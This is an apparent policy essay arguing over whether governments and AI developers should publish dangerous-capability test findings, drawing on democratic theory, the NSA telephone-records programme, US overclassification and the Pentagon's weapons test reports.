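UK AISI, by contrast, has published findings from tests that it ran on American companies' models before their release. In late 2024 it did so jointly with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for OpenAI's o1. Those reports covered biological and cyber abilities. CAISI now withholds such findings, but Americans can still read the British government's findings about American models.

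The comparison is limited because UK AISI also chooses what to release, and outsiders do not know what it withheld about the same models. The models of 2024 were also much weaker at hacking than those of 2026, which made findings about them safer to publish. But the British record is evidence against the idea that developers will refuse early access to any government body that publishes. Anthropic let UK AISI test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, after the institute had published its findings on the earlier Claude model.

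## The argument from democratic oversight

Senator Budd objected to CAISI's silence mainly because he thought it would hurt American researchers and businesses. Many other critics think it is also undemocratic, and that objection would stand even if the secrecy cost no business a cent and made the country slightly safer. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. People who impose serious risks on the public, or who permit others to impose them, must answer to the public.
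2. They answer to the public only if the public can judge their decisions.
3. Judging decisions about AI models requires the findings on what those models can do.
4. No substitute for public knowledge is good enough.

It follows that developers and governments should publish their dangerous capability findings. How much of each finding they should publish depends on how much people need in order to judge.

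Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, set out much of this argument in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* on 17 June 2026, about two weeks after Trump ordered the classified testing of AI models. She concedes that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but objects that outsiders get nothing in return. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive on Congress's behalf. She contrasts this with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Her claim that nobody can use freedom of information requests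 goes slightly too far. Anyone can still file one, as Protect Democracy did, but classification gives officials a ready reason to refuse.

Others had already made the argument about companies. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI. They hold that deliberate regulation is "simply impossible" if neither the public nor most experts know what companies are building. Kokotajlo went further in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), where AGI means AI that matches people in every area. He argued that if a company built such a system in secret, only a few insiders would be checking whether it was safe, and those same people would hold the power it gave them.

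### Bentham, Kant and the duty to answer

The idea that rulers must act in public is older than modern democracy. In *On Publicity*, a chapter of an essay on parliamentary procedure written in 1791, partly for the new French National Assembly, Bentham called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" that should not be a government's regular system. He assumed that people with power will be tempted to misuse it and that they resist temptation better when others are watching. Publicity also lets voters choose based on what their representatives have done, and lets outsiders send the assembly information it lacks.

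Bentham allowed exceptions, most relevantly where publicity would help an enemy. A Benthamite could therefore justify keeping a working exploit secret, but would have a harder time defending a government that published nothing, since that makes secrecy the regular system.

Immanuel Kant's principle, from *Perpetual Peace* (1795), sounds stricter but is looser in practice. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, this is a thought experiment about principles, and officials can pass it while keeping a great deal secret. Police who announced the date of a mafia raid would find an empty building, but they can openly defend the principle of raiding criminals without warning, and nobody thinks the raid unjust. Passing the test also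 proves little, because Kant offered it only as a way to detect wrongs.

An official could publicly announce a policy of withholding attack instructions from a published test report, but not one of withholding results because they embarrass a friendly company. An official with the second policy will describe it differently, perhaps as "withhold findings when national security requires it", which sounds fine in public and covers almost anything. The encyclopedia cites a remedy from the legal philosopher David Luban, who thinks officials are most likely to adopt policies that could survive publicity if they expect those policies to become public. This claim about incentives is plausible, and it gives Kant's followers a reason to support actual publicity, as Bentham did.

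The same conclusion can also be argued from consent. Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, compares collective decisions to agreements, which don't count as real assent if one side has withheld relevant information. His hard case is the American debate before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration gave reasons for war, as a democratic government should, but it relied partly on classified information that the public could not check, and its two main claims turned out to be false. Officials explained themselves at length, but no one outside government was in a position to judge the explanation, which is why the second premise requires more than a statement of reasons.

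These writers were thinking mostly of governments. A company usually answers to the public indirectly, through regulators, courts and customers, so it is less obvious that a developer owes the public its test results. Bruno (2017) argues in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* that private actors also have duties of transparency. A simpler argument also applies in the United States, where the White House insisted in June that it was not overseeing all new models. If that is right, for many models the developer alone decides what risk the public will run, and no official can answer to the public for that decision.

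### Thompson's dilemma

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, gave the standard statement of the difficulty in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Democracy requires citizens to judge what their government does, but they "cannot evaluate some policies and processes because the act of evaluating defeats the policy" (quoted in Chinen). For example, citizens cannot hold a government to account for a secret plan to catch spies, but publishing the plan would defeat it.

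Thompson's solution was to debate the rules for secrecy in public, since the dilemma applies to particular secrets but seldom to those rules. Citizens can openly discuss what kinds of information officials may withhold, for how long and who checks them, and can approve or reject the rules without learning any secrets. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, summarizes this as "second order publicity about first order secrecy", and also includes Thompson's other condition, that the secrecy be necessary.

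For AI testing, this would mean a published rule on when findings can be withheld. Congress might decide, for example, that CAISI must always publish its verdicts, may withhold the details of an attack until someone has fixed the weakness, and must give its reasons to a named reviewer whenever it wants to withhold them for longer. Citizens would then know why a passage was missing and roughly when they could expect to see it, though not what it contained.

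The June halt fails this test badly. The administration invited no debate on its unpublished instruction to CAISI, and Trump's order lets agencies share results "as appropriate", which is hardly a rule.

Publishing a rule is not enough if officials can always claim an exception. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the Leiden philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska describes how this happens. Suppose a government accepts that it must act openly unless a threat passes some level of severity. When a new kind of threat appears that nobody had in mind when setting the level, officials lower the level a little, and the next threat gives them a reason to lower it again. Her example is the British government's refusal to release Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. Ministers had a veto meant for exceptional cases, but the Information Commissioner observed that they seemed always to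 use it against disclosures of this kind, as if each were exceptional by definition.

AI is especially prone to this problem because new models keep acquiring abilities that nobody had when the rule was written. Each new ability will give officials an honest reason to ask for an exception. Mokrosinska concludes that necessity can never give a government advance authority for secrecy, and can at most excuse it afterwards, when a community looks back and finds nothing to regret. That seems too strong. A rule that lists the categories of information officials may withhold, and makes them go back to the legislature to add one, would slow the erosion a good deal, though it wouldn't stop a determined executive.

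### What a voter, a legislator and a hospital could do

The third premise, about evidence, is easiest to test with an example. Suppose a government institute finds that a new model can break into a computer network typical of a medium-sized organisation. The verdict is "threshold crossed". The full finding adds that the model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts with its safeguards off and in 1 of 40 with them on. Each success cost about $300 in computing. In all 12, the model got in through old software for which the maker had already issued a fix. The testers had five days.

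A voter who knows the verdict can ask whether the government responded and whether the developer kept any promises it had made about models over the threshold. The rest of the finding would change little for her directly, because she is unlikely to read it and, if she did, would probably still vote on issues such as prices and health care.

A legislator needs much more than the verdict, which shows that there is a problem but not which law would help. The drop from 12 successes without safeguards to 1 with them suggests that the safeguards work fairly well. The worry is then that someone will steal the model or remove the safeguards, so she might require developers to guard it better. If the figures had been 12 and 11, ordinary customers could do the damage, and she would consider restricting the release. Petty criminals can afford an attack that costs $300, so a law aimed at hostile states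 would miss most of the people likely to try it. If she knows that the testers had five days, she might start by demanding that they get more time.

A legislator could learn the full findings in a closed briefing, but she could not then use them to persuade colleagues who weren't in the room or to explain her vote to the people who elected her.

One of the hospital's two decisions is how to defend itself. From the verdict, its security staff learn only that they should be more careful, which they have been told before. From the full finding, they learn that the model got in through known flaws, so they should spend this year's money on updating old software. Had the flaws been unknown, updating would not have helped, and they would have done better to cut their scanners and drug pumps off from the rest of the network. Hickok makes this point about the classified benchmark, saying that many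 of the security professionals who protect critical infrastructure will not know its results.

The hospital must also decide what to buy. Suppose a supplier offers it a cheap assistant for booking appointments, built on a DeepSeek model. The jailbreak figures that CAISI published in 2025 for DeepSeek and its American rivals would be harder to ignore than the bare verdict "less secure than American models", which the hospital could easily dismiss.

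The hospital is not holding anyone to account in either case. It wants to protect its patients, and a confidential warning would do that about as well as a public one. But the United States has roughly 6,000 hospitals, and a warning sent to all of them will not stay confidential for long.

So the premise is true of only some decisions. People can judge whether the Commerce Department had the legal power to cut off Anthropic's models in June without knowing what the models could do. To judge whether it overreacted, they need the verdict, the scores with and without safeguards, and some account of how good the test was. They also need to see the standard officials used, because they can't otherwise tell whether it was applied fairly. None of the three users in the example needed the test questions or the harmful outputs, so the argument from oversight supports full disclosure but gives almost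 no support to total disclosure.

### Oversight behind closed doors

A defender of secrecy can accept nearly all of this, including that somebody must judge the officials, but deny that it has to be the public. On this view, a committee of legislators, a court or an inspector general can see everything, including harmful outputs that no public report could print, and can step in before a model is released.

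Mokrosinska gives the best philosophical defence of this position. People accept that they must obey a law they voted against, because a fair process produced it. The law's authority therefore doesn't depend on each citizen approving of its content. From this she argues that it doesn't depend on each citizen knowing the content either. Citizens have to know and approve the rules under which officials make decisions, and officials may then keep particular decisions secret as long as someone checks that they follow those rules. She limits the argument to secrets whose existence the public knows about.

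The argument is weakest where it moves from citizens approving a decision to citizens knowing about it. It is fair to ask a citizen to accept a law she thinks mistaken partly because she can campaign to change it, but she cannot campaign against a decision she has never heard of. Mokrosinska replies that overseers act on the citizen's behalf until the records are no longer sensitive and officials release them.

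She acknowledges that such overseers often fail, and collects proposals for improving them. Opposition parties should have seats, as in Germany, where the majority and the minority take turns chairing. Independent experts can replace politicians where party loyalty is too strong. The legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser suggests telling a small group first and letting it vote to pass the information to a larger one, so that members know others may later see how they behaved. Committees should also be able to compel officials to produce documents.

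Defenders of closed government also sometimes argue that politicians think more honestly in private. *Secret Government* makes a careful case for this, and would let legislators deliberate behind closed doors if outside checks held them to account. This may well be right, but a test result is something officials deliberate about, and they could still do so in private after everyone had read it.

In *Secrets and Leaks*, Rahul Sagar (2013), the main critic of closed oversight, argues that states need secrecy but that secret overseers don't solve the problem of trust. They learn only what the executive chooses to show them, and if they discover an abuse, they usually can't tell anyone. Because their own conduct is "shielded from public view" (Sagar, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books), the public can't distinguish a diligent overseer from a lazy or compliant one, and so comes to suspect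 the overseers too.

Judges have a similar difficulty because they doubt their own competence. The Claremont Review describes a 1980 case in which an activist, Morton Halperin, asked the CIA for the names and fees of private lawyers it had hired. The agency replied that a skilled foreign analyst could work out the size of a covert operation from the size of the legal bill. This argument is far-fetched, but the court accepted it on the ground that judges lack the expertise to second-guess an intelligence agency. A judge asked to review a secret finding about an AI model's hacking ability would know even less about the subject.

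### The telephone records

The NSA's telephone records programme is the fullest test of these claims because all the recommended overseers were in place. The agency collected the records on President Bush's authority alone from October 2001 until the surveillance court approved the programme in May 2006. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

A good number of people knew about the programme. More than a dozen judges of the court renewed it over 30 times, each time after hearing only the government's lawyers, and none wrote a full explanation of why it was legal until August 2013. The intelligence committees received briefings. Before Congress renewed the underlying law in 2010 and 2011, the administration prepared a classified paper for all members to read in a secure room. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not make the paper available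 to the rest of the House, so some representatives voted to renew the law without ever having heard of the programme.

The court did act on one serious failure. It had ruled that analysts could search the records only for numbers they had specific reason to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the government admitted that it had been checking incoming records against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, about nine in ten of which had never met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguard "has never functioned effectively", and for some months he made the agency ask the court's permission for nearly every search. This episode is the best evidence for closed oversight in the case, because a judge with access to the facts acted on a violation. But the violation had gone on for more than two and a half years before Walton learned of it, and he learned of it from the government.

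Congress did worse. Eric Posner writes in *Before You Reboot the NSA, Think About This*, his review of Sagar's book, that the few lawmakers who knew of the NSA's activities did nothing about them. That is unfair to Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the law, but could not say what the interpretation was. At a public hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so.

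An unconfirmed report was not enough either. *USA Today* had reported in 2006 that the agency was building a database of domestic calls, but officials would not confirm it. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit that summer because hearing it would have meant confirming or denying a state secret.

In June 2013 *The Guardian* published a surveillance court order that Edward Snowden had leaked. The order named a Verizon company that served the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), so the ACLU could show that the government had taken its records, and could therefore sue. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The ACLU won its appeal in May 2015. Weeks later a statute ended the programme, left the records with the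 telephone companies, and let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government. The statute also required a declassification review of the court's significant opinions, which a Just Security article calls an invaluable source of public understanding. According to the same article, intelligence officials conceded after 2013 that hiding basic facts about the NSA's activities had undercut democratic consent.

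Soon after the programme became public, a poll found that a majority of Americans thought the collection acceptable, and in July 2013 the House voted 217 to 205 against cutting off its funding. It took two years of open debate to end a programme that secret overseers had approved for seven years. The most likely explanation for the different outcome is that the overseers had heard only one side.

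The existence of the programme and the legal rule behind it mattered most in 2013, and a capability finding is neither. Their closest parallel in the AI dispute is the withheld framework. The privacy board's report is a better parallel to a finding, because the board assessed whether something worked, as testers do. Its members had security clearances and read classified files, then published a detailed unclassified report. This counts in favour of using cleared experts, provided they are free to tell the public what they concluded.

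There is also reason to think secret overseers would do somewhat better with AI. A government that tests a commercial model lacks the near-monopoly on knowledge that the NSA had over its own programme, because the developer has its own results and anyone can run a rougher test once the model is on sale. Outsiders could therefore contradict an official who told Congress that a dangerous model was harmless, which Clapper did not have to fear until the leak.

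However, the United States has barely set up a system of private oversight that could take the place of publication. The intelligence committees can question the NSA about its AI benchmark under their general powers, but Trump's order doesn't require anyone to tell them the results, and other committees would normally write laws for the AI industry. People who oppose publication because Congress can oversee the tests in private should support a written requirement to report the results to the intelligence committees.

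Sagar's objection can also be raised against full disclosure, which still leaves out some hazardous material. Someone has to confirm in secret that the omissions are honest, and nobody can fully check that person either. Publication does reduce how much the public must take on trust. An overseer has to vouch for everything, including their own competence, if officials publish nothing, but only for the missing test items if officials publish the verdict, the scores and the method.

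Sagar himself would instead keep most secrets and rely on leaks to the press to expose the worst abuses. In Posner's reading, voters can also punish a government for keeping too many secrets, even when they can't see what the secrets are. That check is real but imprecise, and for AI it would come late. The collection of telephone records had gone on for almost 12 years before a leak exposed it, and an AI model is often out of date within a year.

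### Who would read the findings

Only a few thousand specialists read a technical report on an AI model, so an opponent of publication can fairly ask how publishing it gives power to the public.

Bentham answered the same objection in 1791. He divided the public into three groups: a large number who pay little attention to politics, a smaller number who borrow their opinions from others, and a few who examine the evidence and judge for themselves. Publicity directly helps only the few, but if they judge from facts instead of rumours, the opinions that others borrow improve too. *Official Secrecy* distinguishes citizens who are uninformed because learning takes time and effort from those who are uninformed because their government has concealed the facts. Someone else can do the learning on a citizen's behalf, but only if the facts are available.

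Transformer gives an example from AI. After OpenAI published the results of its biological tests on o1-preview, an independent analyst concluded that the multiple-choice tests could not show whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. A journalist with no training in biology could report that criticism, and a legislator could put it to the company, but only because OpenAI had published enough for the analyst to assess the tests.

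Journalists covering the American framework have had no such material. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), given in support of Protect Democracy's lawsuit, Hendrix describes the effect on Tech Policy Press, the non-profit outlet he edits. His reporters can't compare officials' statements with the framework's text. They also can't tell readers which companies are taking part, or how officials chose the roughly 100 organisations that first regained access to one of the suspended models in June. He would like to investigate whether the government has favoured insiders or donors, though he says he has no evidence that it has. Most of the information he lacks is rules and names, so publishing CAISI's test scores would help him little.

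Citizens also benefit from scrutiny by rivals, who often read published findings more closely than anyone else. Competitors have every reason to look for flaws in a developer's claim that its model is safe, as opposition parties do to notice when a minister ignored a warning. But companies also use transparency rules to find out what their competitors are doing, as The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015) points out. An AI company could study a rival's published finding for hints about how to get the same ability out of its own model, which is another reason to leave the more revealing elicitation techniques out of a public report.

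Publication does not guarantee that any of these readers will examine the findings. *The Limits of Transparency* (The American Interest, 2015) reprints a reply in which Bruce Cain, a political scientist at Stanford, complained of "shockingly little empirical research" on transparency. Bruno thinks that disclosure by itself often fails to produce the results its supporters promise, and that it needs people who can interpret what officials release and challenge what they withhold. For AI findings, those people are mostly a few dozen specialists at universities, non-profits and specialist news outlets, many of whom depend on AI companies for access or on a few donors for money.

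## Overclassification and whether it carries over to AI testing

When officials refuse to publish a finding, they usually say that publication would be dangerous. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the finding, but they can look at past cases in which American officials gave the same reason for secrecy and the information later came out. The reason has often held up badly. It is less clear whether that record should make anyone doubt officials who withhold AI test results, because most government secrets are less useful to an attacker than a working method for misusing a model.

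### How American classification works

In her testimony to a Senate committee, *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*, Goitein (2023) says that officials overclassify when they classify information that needs no protection, classify it at a higher level than its sensitivity warrants, or keep it classified after it has stopped being sensitive. A testing centre would do the first by classifying a finding that a model is harmless, the second by marking a vague description of an attack as Top Secret, and the third by keeping the attack secret after everyone had fixed the weakness it used.

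Presidents set most classification rules by executive order. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which a statute makes secret from its creation. Under President Obama's 2009 order, an official with the authority to classify must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to harm national security, and that the information falls into a listed category. One category is scientific and technological matters relating to national security, which would easily cover an AI test. The official then chooses between Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage disclosure might do, and sets a date for declassification. The default is 10 years and the usual maximum is 25. The official must be able to describe the damage but doesn't have to write the description down, and normally nobody reviews the decision.

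Only 1,491 officials had this authority in 2021. Most classification is "derivative", meaning someone with a security clearance writes a document or email that repeats classified information and has to mark it accordingly. More than four million people hold clearances. In the 2017 fiscal year, the last with published counts when Goitein testified, officials made just over 50,000 original decisions and nearly 50 million derivative ones. The office that oversees the system estimated that the government spent a little over $18 billion protecting classified information that year. That includes guards, vetting and secure computers for secrets that deserve protection, so it is a poor guide to the cost of overclassification.

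People with clearances can challenge a marking internally. Anyone else can ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification, appeal within the agency if it refuses, and then appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which is made up of senior officials from several departments and the intelligence agencies. In 2021 agencies released some or all of the document in about 99% of these reviews, and Goitein says a "substantial majority" of appeals to the panel tend to succeed.

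These rates are impressive, particularly for the panel, whose members have security concerns of their own and still often overrule the agency. But "some" of a document may be one paragraph, and people tend to request documents they have reason to think are harmless. Many of the documents are also decades old, and releasing them now doesn't show that officials were wrong to classify them. The reviews are slow too, and the panel has a large and growing backlog. Someone who requested a finding about an AI model this way would probably receive it after the model had gone out of use.

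### What the estimates rest on

Official inquiries have criticized overclassification for about as long as the modern system has existed. In 1956 a Defense Department committee under Charles Coolidge, an assistant secretary, warned that overclassification had "reached serious proportions". In 1997 a bipartisan commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan found that the government too often used classification to keep the public from understanding how it made policy. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that security rules "nurture overclassification" and keep agencies from sharing what they know. For example, the CIA had not told the FBI that one of the future hijackers had entered the United States.

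The members of these bodies could read the material they said was overclassified, and some had spent their careers in defence and intelligence. Their agreement over half a century is the best evidence that overclassification is a real problem, but it gives little indication of the problem's size. For that, people usually rely on estimates by individual officials.

Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, thought only 10% of classification was for the legitimate protection of secrets. Carol Haave, a deputy under secretary of defense, put overclassification at 50% in 2004. *Secrecy's End* (Hathaway, 2021) reports that J. William Leonard, who then ran the office that oversees classification, said more than half of classified information should not be classified. In 2016 the chairman of a House committee told a hearing that estimates of overclassification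 ranged from 50% to 90%.

Neither Goitein nor Hathaway describes any measurement behind these figures, such as a check of randomly sampled documents. The figures are also less independent than they look, because Haave and Leonard gave theirs at the same hearing and the chairman's range probably repeats the earlier guesses. Leonard's complaint also differed from the others'. He said that much of this information "may meet the criteria for classification" and still shouldn't be classified, which means that officials were following rules that were too broad.

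The estimate closest to AI testing came from a 1970 Defense Science Board task force on scientific and technical information, chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz. It thought the government could benefit from classifying perhaps as much as 90% less of this information. This too was a tentative expert judgement, and it concerned the physics and engineering of the 1960s.

Gabriel Schoenfeld, who defended official secrecy in *Necessary Secrets* (2010), replies that critics overstate the problem. Much of their evidence is consistent with this view. The 50 million classification decisions of 2017 include every routine email that repeated something already secret, so they don't represent 50 million separate secrets. Critics have also had 80 years to collect absurd examples, such as a wartime Navy report on shark attacks that stayed classified until 1958, and a "Merry Christmas" email that Michael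 Hayden, a former NSA director, said he received marked Top Secret. Any system this large would produce some examples like these even if it made the right decision 99 times in 100.

Still, most of the people who gave the high estimates were insiders with little to gain by embarrassing their own agencies. Even if the true share were only 10%, about five million markings a year would be mistaken. The evidence supports the claim that overclassification is common, but the estimates of 50% and 90% don't give the probability that a particular secret is harmless.

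### Why withholding is the safe choice

The causes of overclassification matter more for AI than its exact rate, because the same causes may operate where no one has measured the rate. The Coolidge committee identified the main cause in 1956. It found that superiors might severely criticise a subordinate for letting sensitive information out, but rarely criticised anyone for protecting too much.

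An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an official at a testing centre has to decide whether to publish a report on a model. Publishing would be worth 5 points to the public, through better defences and laws, but there is a 1% chance that it would also help someone do harm worth 200 points. The expected harm is 2 points, so publishing would benefit the public by 3 points on average.

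Her own payoffs are different. If the report contributes to an attack, she loses 50 points from the damage to her career. If nothing goes wrong, she gains 0.1 points from a little gratitude. On average, she therefore loses about 0.4 points by publishing and nothing by withholding.

More generally, if *p* is the chance that a report does harm, the public gains from publication when

*p* × 200 < 5, or *p* < 2.5%,

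but the official gains only when

*p* × 50 < 0.1, or *p* < 0.2%.

She will withhold every report with a risk between 0.2% and 2.5%, even though the public would be better off if she published them all. She doesn't have to be dishonest or especially timid to do this. If she published 100 reports that each carried a 1% risk, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would contribute to harm.

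The rules let the government punish overclassification, but Goitein found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the authority to classify because of it. President Nixon's order allowed reprimands for repeated abuse, and Obama's extended the penalties to people who overclassify through negligence. Agencies have no regular way of finding out who overclassifies. In 1994 a commission for the Defense Secretary and the CIA director proposed that each agency appoint an ombudsman to check samples of classified documents and identify who had made the mistakes, but the government never adopted the idea.

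In the invented example, such checks could work without harsh penalties. If the ombudsman reviewed one withheld report in ten, and the official lost 11.5 points for a wrongly withheld one, she would publish whenever the public stood to gain. That penalty is less than a quarter of what she would lose for a harmful release.

Officials have several other reasons to overclassify. Busy officials don't have time to check each document carefully. A secret document gets more attention than an open one, and so does its author. Agencies exchange secrets with each other and hide them from rivals, and a planner who expects objections to a project can move it to a channel that critics aren't cleared to read.

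Officials also classify things that would embarrass them. A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memo on radiation experiments told staff to classify documents that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Erwin Griswold, who had argued the Nixon administration's case against newspapers publishing the Pentagon Papers, wrote in 1989 that classifiers worry mainly about embarrassment. It is hard to know how common this is, because an official who hides something embarrassing normally gives a security reason, and may half believe it.

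### The Pentagon's weapons test reports

The closest parallel to CAISI's silence is a long dispute over the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), another government office that tests dangerous technology. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. It judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions, and the law requires it to report to Congress every year. For decades, journalists and watchdog groups used the public version of this report to learn which weapons had serious flaws.

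In December 2021 the office's acting director, Raymond O'Toole, announced two unclassified editions of its next report. One would be public. The other, for Congress and the Defense Department only, would contain "controlled unclassified information", a marking for material that isn't classified but that officials want to restrict. O'Toole said that some details shouldn't reach adversaries. He also conceded, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021), that Congress would not think the plan met the spirit of the law. The armed services, which were buying the weapons, would decide what to mark and so would control what the public learned about the weapons' failures.

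DOT&E's introduction to the public edition, published in January 2022, set out the office's plans over several pages but did not mention the other edition. DOT&E disclosed only in notes further in that it had moved information on 22 weapons programmes to that edition. Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022) described what was missing. For the CH-53K, a Marine Corps helicopter that had needed fixes for more than 100 technical flaws, the public edition described the aircraft and listed the tests but did not assess how it had performed. For an Air Force command system, the public edition gave the favourable verdict but withheld the details.

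The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, then obtained the restricted edition and shared it with journalists. Breaking Defense found marked passages on 58 programmes, so the public edition had given readers no warning about 36 of them. Nearly all the marked material in the section on the F-35 fighter had already appeared in public reports or open hearings. It included the number of known defects, an engine shortage that Congress had discussed publicly, and a list of the aircraft's weapons that anyone could find online.

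This is unusually good evidence of unnecessary secrecy, because outsiders could compare what officials had hidden with what was already public. But it covers the section on the F-35, the most closely watched weapon in the country. Some of the other withheld passages sound more sensitive, such as those on how well an aircraft carrier's combat system defeats the threats it was built for and how vulnerable a Navy transport aircraft is to enemy fire. Dan Grazier, the POGO analyst who examined the F-35 material, agreed that the Pentagon should protect details such as the aircraft's radar signature and specific cyber weaknesses.

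Members of Congress could read the restricted edition, but several still objected, partly because journalists and outside groups could not. The R Street Institute's *Coalition to Pentagon* reproduces a letter in which a politically mixed coalition asked the office to publish all its unclassified findings. Congress amended the statute in December 2022. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* now requires that if the director sends Congress a classified or controlled report, Congress also get a version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls".

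The next report, in January 2023, had a single public edition. DOT&E's director wrote in the introduction that this met "both the spirit and letter" of the law, though DOT&E had still consulted the offices that run the weapons programmes about what it could include. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) gives an example of what changed. A year earlier, DOT&E had withheld all performance details for the Army's new Microsoft-made combat goggles. The new report disclosed that soldiers using their existing equipment consistently did better than those wearing the goggles. Most wearers had reported symptoms such as nausea, headaches or disorientation, and the tested version had not improved on faults found earlier. This information would be of little use to an enemy but would matter a great deal to taxpayers and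 to soldiers about to be issued the goggles.

The victory lasted about three and a half years. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, and its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. The GAO, Congress's auditor, later found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, as POGO documented. The office began asking readers for an access card that the military issues to its own personnel and contractors.

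In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that the reports be made public again and said that all of them were unclassified (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). POGO thinks the removal breaks both the 2022 wording and a separate law that requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online. The card was still required at the end of August, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The office had also taken its reports down for a time after the attacks of September 2001, but Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports* notes that the office gave journalists paper copies during that period.

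Supporters of publication can take some encouragement from 2022, when pressure and a precise statute reversed a bad decision within a year. The events of 2026 are more discouraging. The weapons testers took their reports down despite a law requiring them to publish, and CAISI has no comparable law.

### What carries over to AI

The lopsided penalties that encourage overclassification carry over to AI testing almost unchanged. An official who publishes a finding that later helps an attacker can expect hearings and press coverage, while one who withholds a harmless finding will probably face no consequences. The Canadian advice to withhold whatever "could assist malicious actors" would produce the same caution even in a civilian agency that classified nothing.

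The problem is getting worse as American testing moves towards the NSA and the White House. CAISI belongs to a standards agency that routinely publishes its work, whereas the NSA is one of the most secretive agencies in the government. Once officials classify a benchmark, anyone who repeats one of its results in an email or a briefing must classify that too, so more material becomes secret without anyone deciding that it should.

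Developers have motives for secrecy that officials lack. A finding that a model helps with weapons can frighten customers, attract lawsuits and invite regulation. Company secrets also have no expiry date, and outsiders have no panel to appeal to. But commercial motives don't always favour silence. A company that sells cybersecurity tools may be happy to announce that its model is extremely good at finding flaws, and OpenAI publicly placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest threshold. Companies are more likely to publish selectively, reporting impressive abilities and saying less about weak safeguards or rushed tests. The armed services had a similar interest when they marked up the weapons reports, since they wanted their programmes to survive.

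AI testing is also new. Government classifiers had more than 2,000 guides in 2017, some of them hundreds of pages long, and still made many mistakes. AI testers have only a few general documents, so they rely more on their own judgement, and by the arithmetic above they will lean towards withholding. Disclosure can be uneven even in an established field. O'Toole warned that readers of the weapons report would find a type of information for one programme and not for another. But people in a new field have no old habits to unlearn. Many AI testers came from universities where publishing is normal, and governments could still write good guides before bad practice sets in.

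A default period of 10 years, which is short for a military secret, would also be far too long for AI. Many findings would stop mattering within months but remain secret, which is the third form of overclassification. The order allows officials to set earlier dates, but they would have to do so deliberately in each case.

The main reason to doubt the parallel is that some AI findings are more dangerous than the usual government secret. One of Goitein's examples is a 2006 diplomatic cable with a classified paragraph about wedding customs in Dagestan, which no enemy could use. Even a flaw in a fighter jet helps only someone with the means to fight one. A reliable way of getting a model to write attack software would immediately help anyone with access to the model.

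In the invented example, this means raising the harm from 200 points to, say, 600. With a 1% risk, the public then loses 6 points on average, more than the 5 it gains, so the report should stay secret. The official's incentives haven't changed, and she would have withheld the report in both cases, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from her decision about which case this is. The history of overclassification is a good reason to give little weight to an official's bare statement that a finding is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the finding is safe.

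How much suspicion is fair also depends on what officials have withheld. A verdict, a score or a statement that testers had only five days is much more like the wedding paragraph or the F-35 defect counts than a working attack is. So is any type of information that the government used to publish without evident harm. In 2017, according to Hathaway, the Pentagon classified counts of troops overseas that it had routinely published. A lawsuit later led to their release, and they showed that President Trump had not reduced troop levels in Iraq until the very end of his first term, despite his promises. CAISI, too, used to publish comparisons of models' safeguards, and the government has not identified any harm they did.

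### Harmless pieces and harmful wholes

An official can accept all this and still refuse to publish a harmless-looking score by arguing that someone could combine it with other harmless facts into something dangerous. American lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The CIA made this argument about its lawyers' fees in the Halperin case. The executive order on classification also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that needs protection.

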